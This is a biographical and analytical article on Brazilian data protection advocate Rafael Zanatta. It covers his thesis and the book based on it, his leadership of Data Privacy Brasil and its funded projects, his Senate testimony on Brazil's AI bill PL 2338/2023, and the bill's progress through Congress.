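Zanatta was writing about people he worked with. In the preliminary note to the book, he acknowledges that he helped build Idec's suit against ViaQuatro. He defends this closeness by citing Umberto Eco's advice that students choose a subject whose sources are within their reach.

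Zanatta's involvement in the field clearly helped his research. He knew people who had drafted the LGPD and people who were suing under it, and a Ford Foundation project on strategic litigation supported his interviews with the directors and lawyers of digital rights groups. But the lawsuits he presents as good examples came from groups he had ties to. He had worked for Idec, and a footnote lists him among the teachers of a 2019 data protection course for the São Paulo public defenders, who later brought the facial recognition case. The suits he criticises most came from associations that had acted alone. His reasons are specific enough for readers to check, and he criticises Idec too. Still, his section on research ethics covers the consent and anonymity of his interviewees, not his own part in the events.

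Zanatta's reporting of his failed hypotheses counts in his favour. As a campaigner for the LGPD, he had good reason to expect that companies had tried to weaken collective lawsuits, but he reported that he found no evidence that they had.

### The 2023 book

Editora Letramento published the thesis as a 380-page book in 2023. The book keeps the main title and the order of the chapters, from the dictatorship to the courts, but the subtitle changed from "the defence of rights between authoritarianism and democracy" to "vectors of interpretation". Zanatta dedicated both versions to Danilo Doneda, a leading data protection scholar who died in late 2022. Doneda had asked him in 2020 how the research could make organisations and the justice system work better, which may explain why so much of it reads as advice to litigants.

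In the preface, Abramovay praises the book's theoretical rigour and its history of the struggles over personal data under the dictatorship. Mendes wrote the presentation. Abramovay supervised the thesis and Mendes examined it, so neither is an independent reviewer.

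## How did he come to lead Data Privacy Brasil, and what has he done there?

Zanatta was still writing his thesis when he became a director of the Data Privacy Brasil Research Association, which formally began in March 2020. The association grew out of Data Privacy Ensino, a for-profit school that teaches data protection, which Bruno Bioni and Renato Leite Monteiro had founded in 2018. It was a legally separate non-profit for research and advocacy.

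Data Privacy Brasil's *Annual Report 2020* lists only Bioni and Monteiro as founders of the school, so Zanatta is a founder of the association but not of the school. According to his IAPP biography, he founded the association with Bioni and Monteiro. The annual report lists Monteiro, who then worked for Twitter Brasil, as a member of the advisory board, but he could still have helped to found the association.

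None of his biographies explains why they chose Zanatta. His years at Idec are the most likely reason, since the association wanted to influence policy and he had campaigned for the LGPD.

### The first year

Bioni and Zanatta ran the association together in 2020. Mariana Rielli, who had joined Data Privacy Brasil in 2019, was head of projects. The annual report also lists three coordinators, twelve researchers and journalists, and eight consultants. They worked on eight projects:

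| Project | Coordinators | Funder or partner |
|---|---|---|
| Observatory on privacy and data protection | Bioni | Google and Facebook |
| Ten years of a national privacy seminar | Bioni | NIC.br, which administers Brazil's internet domains |
| Personal data in the pandemic | Bioni and Zanatta | Access Now |
| Surveillance and public security | Bioni and Zanatta | Open Society Foundations |
| Public defenders and data protection | Bioni and Zanatta | Ford Foundation |
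| "Techno-authoritarianism" | Zanatta and others | Open Society Foundations |
| Children's data | Zanatta | Alana |
| Competition law and digital markets | Zanatta | Not given |

The association received 2.9 million reais and spent only 1.2 million because most projects started in the second half of the year. International philanthropies and NGOs gave 62 per cent of the money, Brazilian ones 26 per cent and companies 12 per cent.

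The corporate money was a possible conflict of interest, because Google and Facebook supported the observatory while Zanatta's competition project was studying their purchases of Waze, Fitbit, Instagram and WhatsApp. The association's policy required independent reviewers to examine any contribution above 200,000 reais, and the directors had to refuse it if two reviewers objected. The rule is sensible, though the annual report gives no example of a refusal. The competition project still went ahead, and probably led to *Data, Digital Markets and Competition*, a book Zanatta edited in 2022.

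### Three projects he coordinated

Public defenders are state-paid lawyers for people who cannot afford their own. They hold a lot of data about their clients, and they can sue companies and governments that misuse data. The association wanted to train them both to protect the data they hold and to defend people against misuse by others. Its staff first interviewed sixteen defenders and other public servants, and used the answers to write case studies. From September to November 2020, seventy people from defenders' offices took the course, which included a simulated data governance programme. The association then followed the committees preparing real programmes in Rio de Janeiro and São Paulo.

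São Paulo's defenders later helped to bring the metro facial recognition suit that Zanatta's thesis presents as a model. The course can't explain much of this, because the defenders had already gone to court for documents in 2020. *ECA Digital e cultura de direitos digitais* (Zanatta, 2026) lists more of the organisation's courses for defenders between 2021 and 2023, and one in 2025 for the staff of the ANPD.

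In 2020 the federal government issued a provisional measure on sharing phone companies' customer data with IBGE, the national statistics institute. The pandemic project led the association to join the Supreme Court case against the measure as an *amicus curiae*, an outside party that offers the court arguments. The association argued that data protection is a fundamental right of its own, and the court agreed. Zanatta and Bioni coordinated the project, but the annual report doesn't name the person who addressed the judges, so the argument is best credited to the association.

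Zanatta coordinated the project on techno-authoritarianism with Clarissa Gross and Estela Aranha. It examined how the state could use shared databases and new technology against civil liberties. In October 2020 the government named the first five directors of the ANPD, and the association compared them with the heads of data protection authorities in twenty countries. Three of the five had ties to military institutions, which was a good reason to question the ANPD's independence, though a director's background doesn't show how they will decide cases. More than 170 articles in the Brazilian press mentioned the study. The project also produced a podcast episode comparing Renape, the 1970s register plan that Zanatta discusses in his thesis, with the Citizen's Base Register, a newer federal database.

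### From two directors to one

Rielli became co-executive director in July 2023. *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* (Zanatta and Rielli, 2024) still identifies Bioni as a co-director in December 2024, so three people apparently shared the leadership for a time. A news item on Data Privacy Brasil's *Vanessa Nobre* page still calls Zanatta co-director in June 2026.

Rielli left her post the next month. By 30 August 2026, Data Privacy Brasil listed only Zanatta as an executive director, with Bioni as chair of the Members' Council and Rielli as a member. Tech Policy Press and other biographies call Zanatta "co-director", a title that therefore describes the earlier arrangement.

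The merger of the school and the association has two dates, 2023 and 2026, probably because they were presenting themselves as one organisation by about 2023 and completed the merger in 2026. The two bodies shared a name and social media accounts from the start, and a financial analyst has worked for both since February 2022. Data Privacy Brasil's *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025), submitted to Congress in September 2025, already described the organisation as a union of the two, but the organisation's current website dates their integration to 2026.

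### What he has said about regulating AI

Brazil's main AI bill, PL 2338/2023, began with a committee of jurists that the Senate set up to draft it. Bioni was a member. Zanatta, who was not, was one of six speakers at the committee's hearing on enforcement on 13 May 2022, recorded in Senado Federal's *Ata da 5ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022). He later told senators that Data Privacy Brasil had used the 2022 hearings to propose "polycentric" regulation, in which several authorities share the work.

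His fullest public statement is a speech he gave to the Senate by video on 11 June 2024, on the organisation's behalf (transcript in Senado Federal, *76ª Sessão de Debates Temáticos*, 2024). He defended the bill's main idea, which is to put heavier duties on AI systems that could do more harm. He argued that the state cannot foresee every danger of a new technology, so companies, researchers and the public have to help find them. They can only do this if companies are open about their systems, and he therefore supported transparency duties at every level of risk. He had taken a similar view of risk in data protection since 2018.

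Zanatta also rejected the idea that Brazil had to copy Europe or the United States. He said that principles in the bill that might look new, such as precaution and the right to contest a decision, came from consumer, environmental and children's law. He praised the latest draft for treating autonomous weapons as an unacceptable risk. His two main worries were the use of children's pictures to train AI systems and the treatment of the workers who label data and moderate content.

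His one large request was to reopen the debate on a moratorium on facial recognition. He said that social scientists had shown the technology's effects on vulnerable groups, and that the constitution requires Brazil to reduce the oppression of such groups. Another speaker, Pablo Nunes of a network of public security observatories, cited American studies of three facial recognition programs. All three made more mistakes with Black women than with white men, and the gap could exceed 30 percentage points.

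Other speakers thought the bill went too far. Marcelo Almeida, of the software industry association Abes, complained that it had grown from the 10 articles of an earlier proposal to 74. By his count, 95 per cent of it dealt with rights and duties and only 5 per cent with innovation. He wanted a shorter law of general principles. Ana Frazão, a law professor, had already argued against this in the same session, saying that a vague law would either have no effect or leave judges to invent the rules case by case, which would be worse for legal certainty. Almeida's percentages are also a poor guide to the burden on a typical company, because the heaviest duties apply only to high-risk systems.

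Dora Kaufman, an AI specialist, made a better objection. She thought the duties for high-risk systems were so complex and expensive that they would favour large companies, which can afford lawyers and engineers to comply. Zanatta had supported lighter rules for new entrants, and said the ANPD had already used them successfully in data protection. Kaufman knew the bill had special provisions for small firms, but doubted they were enough. Neither estimated the costs. Kaufman also asked for more time because she did not think the bill was ready for a vote.

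### Why he backed a weaker bill

The committee handling the bill approved a revised text on 5 December 2024, and Zanatta and Rielli published their article before the full Senate voted. They called for the bill to pass because its central structure had survived. Everyone affected by an AI system would have rights to know they were dealing with one, to data protection and to freedom from unlawful discrimination. People affected by a high-risk system would have further rights. For example, a job applicant screened out by a program could ask for an explanation, contest the decision and request a human review, although the company could withhold trade secrets.

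They also opposed a law made up only of principles, which much of the private sector had wanted in 2021 and 2022, because they thought a law without specific rules for dangerous uses would not work. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Brazil* (Figueira, Garrote and Zanatta, 2024) describes the same division between supporters of minimal state intervention and self-regulation and a large group of scholars, lawyers and activists who think this is insufficient.

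The new text gave enforcement to a national system, the SIA, with the ANPD coordinating existing regulators such as Anatel and the central bank. This is close to the polycentric model Zanatta had recalled in June. Companies had also pressed for a larger role for sectoral regulators, so it is hard to say how much he influenced the outcome.

Zanatta and Rielli acknowledged that the bill had lost some protections. At the request of the National Confederation of Industries, the senator in charge had removed rules on mass layoffs and the right of workers to take part in assessing an AI system's impact. The committee had also dropped a requirement that developers of generative AI look for and reduce foreseeable risks before selling a system.

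Facial recognition was another defeat. The bill prohibits real-time remote identification in public places but allows four exceptions, including one for executing arrest warrants. A camera used to find wanted people has to scan everyone who passes, so this exception could undo much of the ban. Zanatta and Rielli note that Data Privacy Brasil had opposed such systems throughout 2024.

They still viewed the committee's agreement "very positively" and warned against further changes. This was politically reasonable, since business groups were still trying to remove more from the bill. But the loss of the workers' role is more serious than this praise suggests, especially for Zanatta, whose thesis had treated impact assessments as something people might demand together. The bill still gives rights to groups as well as individuals, and would make the conclusions of impact assessments public, subject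 to trade secret protection.

### Where the bill stands

The Senate passed the artificial intelligence bill on 10 December 2024 (Brasil de Fato, *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial*, 2024). It sent the bill to the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025 (Senado Federal, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, 2023). Data Privacy Brasil (2025) summarised the twelve hearings that a special committee of the Chamber held between May and September. The committee had planned to debate and decide on the bill by December 2025 (Câmara dos Deputados, *Plano de Trabalho*, 2025).

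That month the government sent Congress a second bill to create the SIA. *Brazil's AI Act*, a guide by the law firm Barbieri Advogados, explains that the bill was needed because only the executive may propose laws that create or expand public bodies and their spending. The Senate may therefore have acted unconstitutionally when it gave the ANPD new powers. MLex's *ANPD supports Brazilian government's AI bill, outlines governance plans* reports that Iagê Miola, one of the ANPD's directors, supported the second bill.

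The Chamber had still not voted by late May 2026, when an opinion article in Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026) argued that the bill could create the uncertainty it was meant to remove. Barbieri Advogados expected the October elections to delay the bill until 2027 if Congress did not finish by August. *ANPD terá centro de IA e reforça estrutura para fiscalizar novas tecnologias* (Lobato, 2026) suggests that AI bills were still before Congress on 2 September. Zanatta's 2024 comments therefore concern a text that the deputies could still change, and any significant change would send it back to the Senate.

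### Other posts and memberships

| Body | Zanatta's role | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Global Network Initiative | Alternate board member, without a vote | Since January 2025, no end date given |
| University of São Paulo law school | Postdoctoral researcher | Current in August 2026 |
| São Paulo bar's commission on children's rights | Member of its digital technologies working group | Current in August 2026 |
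| Lavits | Member | Undated, possibly past |
| Iberc | Member | Undated, possibly past |
| Vulnera | Member | Past |

The Global Network Initiative brings together technology companies, investors, academics and civil society groups to protect privacy and free expression. Zanatta won a vote for a civil society seat left vacant when Usama Khilji became vice-chair. As an alternate, he represents civil society groups on the board but has no vote. The Global Network Initiative also mentions that Data Privacy Brasil has a seat on the national council that advises on data protection, though Bioni, not Zanatta, holds that seat.

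His postdoctoral post is a research position for people who already have a doctorate. His biographies don't name his subject or supervisor.

The IAPP biography and BrCris list Zanatta as a member of Lavits and Iberc. Lavits is the network of surveillance researchers that worked with Idec on the ViaQuatro case. Iberc, the Brazilian Institute of Civil Liability, studies when someone must pay for harm they have caused. Zanatta's August 2026 biography omits both. He may have left them, or the organisation that published the biography may have shortened it.

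Tech Policy Press describes Zanatta as a former member of Vulnera, a group at the Free University of Brussels that studies data protection for vulnerable people. He spoke on the same subject at an online IAPP event in January 2023, including the importance of involving vulnerable people in design.

He was a full member of the bar's commission on children's rights for the 2022–2025 term, and now belongs to its working group on digital technologies. This continues the work on children's data he coordinated in 2020. In March 2026 he gave a presentation on the ECA Digital, a 2025 law that protects children online. In June he criticised how the law was being implemented, speaking on an age verification panel at a workshop in Brasília on verifiable credentials, which are digital proofs of facts about a person.
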